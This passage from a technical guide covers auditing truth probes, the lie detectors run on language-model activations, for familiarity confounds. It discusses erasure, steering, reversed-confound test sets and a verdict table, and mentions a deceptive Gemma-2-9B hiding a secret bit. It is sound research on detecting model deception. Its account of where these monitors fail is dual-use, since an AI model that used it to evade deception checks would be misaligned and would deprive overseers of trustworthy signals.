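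The experiments used image models, but the proof applies to any vectors, including a language model's activations. The practical difficulty is that famous falsehoods and rare truths are scarce in most data. In each fold of the X-ray data, the researchers had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 images that showed a tube but no collapsed lung.

Checks on the erasure can also mislead. A linear classifier trained and scored on the data used to fit LEACE has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction. After erasure, linear classifiers reached 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs of faces, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. A non-linear truth probe could therefore still use familiarity after LEACE.

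### Steering familiarity and watching the truth score

Steering tests whether the truth score responds to familiarity inside the model. The researcher adds a familiarity direction $d$, scaled by $\alpha$, at an early layer and applies the truth probe at its usual layer. Steering at the probe's own layer would add no information, because it changes every score by the same amount, $\alpha\,(\theta \cdot d)$, which can be calculated without running the model.

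If the score moves, it depends on familiarity, but it may also depend on truth. In the worked audit, pushing rare subjects all the way to "famous" would raise their average score from 0.5 to 0.9 for true statements and from 0.2 to 0.6 for false ones, but the truth gap would still be 0.3.

Steering familiarity can also move a truth probe's score by changing what the model recalls. Ferrando and colleagues found that steering Gemma 2 towards "unfamiliar" reduced the attention that retrieves facts about the entity. Even a probe that tracked only truth would then lose signal, because the model would have retrieved fewer facts to check the claim against. Steering a true and a false statement about the same subject helps separate these explanations. If both scores shift equally, the probe has a familiarity offset, and if the gap between them shrinks, retrieval has probably suffered. The published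 familiarity experiments can't settle this because Ferrando and colleagues and Brzezinka measured effects such as refusals, not truth scores.

An unchanged score doesn't prove independence either, because the chosen direction or strength may have had little effect on the model. Jayabahu found a direction that ranked a secret bit perfectly, yet adding it to the activations of a deceptive Gemma-2-9B changed at most 2 of 1,000 answers at the layers and strengths tested.

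### Test sets that reverse a confound

The most direct check on a repaired probe is to test it on data where false items are about famous subjects more often than true items are. If 20% of true items and 80% of false ones were about famous subjects, a pure familiarity probe would have an AUROC of 0.20. The AUROC of the probe in the worked audit would fall from 0.96 to 0.51, although it would still be 0.98 within each familiarity group.

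von Klinski and colleagues built reversed sets for three other confounds in their September 2026 stress test of lie detectors:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains a game that awards points for wrong answers, so the model considers the false answer more probable than the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, but nothing in the prompt tells it to express that belief.
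- **Compliance.** The true answer breaks a formatting rule and the false one follows it.

The table gives the AUROC for truth of four earlier probes and the researchers' own, all on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe's training data | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in chat format | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
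| Statements under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Chat-format statements plus forced wrong answers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last probe is an example of balancing. The researchers added yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, and labelled both replies by whether they were factually correct. On these questions, the model gave the false reply more than 99% of the probability. An ablation that left out one extra topic showed that the gain came from the added questions rather than the wider subject matter.

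The new probe's perfect scores are unsurprising, since its training data deliberately reversed likelihood and compliance. The role-play data is a better test, because both the true and the false answers follow a prompt that assigns a character with false beliefs. The new probe scored 0.98 on this data for Llama, 0.90 for Gemma 3 and 0.99 for Gemma 4. The "Did you lie?" probe shows why testing only for known confounds is not enough. On Gemma 4 it scored at least 0.99 on all three reversed sets but only 0.17 on the role-play data, so something other than those confounds must have affected it.

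None of this rules out familiarity as a confound. The example questions in the likelihood set are about numbers, such as whether 11 is prime, so their subjects don't vary in obscurity. The game also changes which answers are probable within one conversation, but not which facts were common in pretraining. If the same game asked about Casablanca, the model might give "Niger" a higher probability, while a probe for fact frequency would still score "Morocco" higher and pass the test.

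Marks and Tegmark's control, a probe trained on likely and unlikely text, has a similar limit. It is evidence that truth probes don't detect only the probability of the text, but the probes could still be detecting whether the model recognizes the subject. A sentence can have an obscure subject and a probable ending, as "Tiztoutine is in Morocco" might for a model that associates such names with Morocco.

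Another design keeps truth fixed and varies only the confound. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared false claims that a historical figure would have believed with false claims on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. When a prompt assigned the model that role, the believed falsehoods kept higher truth-probe scores for all 15 personas. The equivalent test for familiarity compares falsehoods about famous subjects with falsehoods about rare ones. The difference is 0.4 in the worked audit, and truth can't explain it because both sets of claims are false.

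### From results to verdicts

In the table, "truth" means whatever separates true from false claims at equal familiarity. Lu's results show that this could be the model's own judgement. "Known" facts are those that pass a knowledge check based on the model's output.

| Result | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| High AUROC in every band, and rare truths score above famous falsehoods | Measured familiarity doesn't explain the score | Keep the probe and test it on data with the confound reversed |
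| High AUROC in every band, but famous falsehoods score above rare truths | Truth plus a familiarity offset | Set a cut-off per band, or retrain on balanced data |
| High AUROC for famous subjects, about 0.5 for known rare facts | The truth direction doesn't carry over | Add known rare facts to the training data |
| About 0.5 in every band, but a probe retrained on balanced data works | The original probe reads familiarity | Replace it |
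| About 0.5 in every band for known facts, even after balanced retraining | No linear truth signal found at that layer and token | Try other layers, answer tokens or a non-linear probe |
| About 0.5 on facts that the model doesn't know | The model lacks the information | Check claims against outside sources |
| High AUROC with random false objects, about 0.5 with strongly associated ones | Fact frequency, or belief if the model accepts the falsehoods | Train on associated falsehoods that the model can recognize as false |
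| Failure after erasing a direction found in imbalanced data | Undecided, because erasure may have removed truth | Estimate the direction within each label and repeat |
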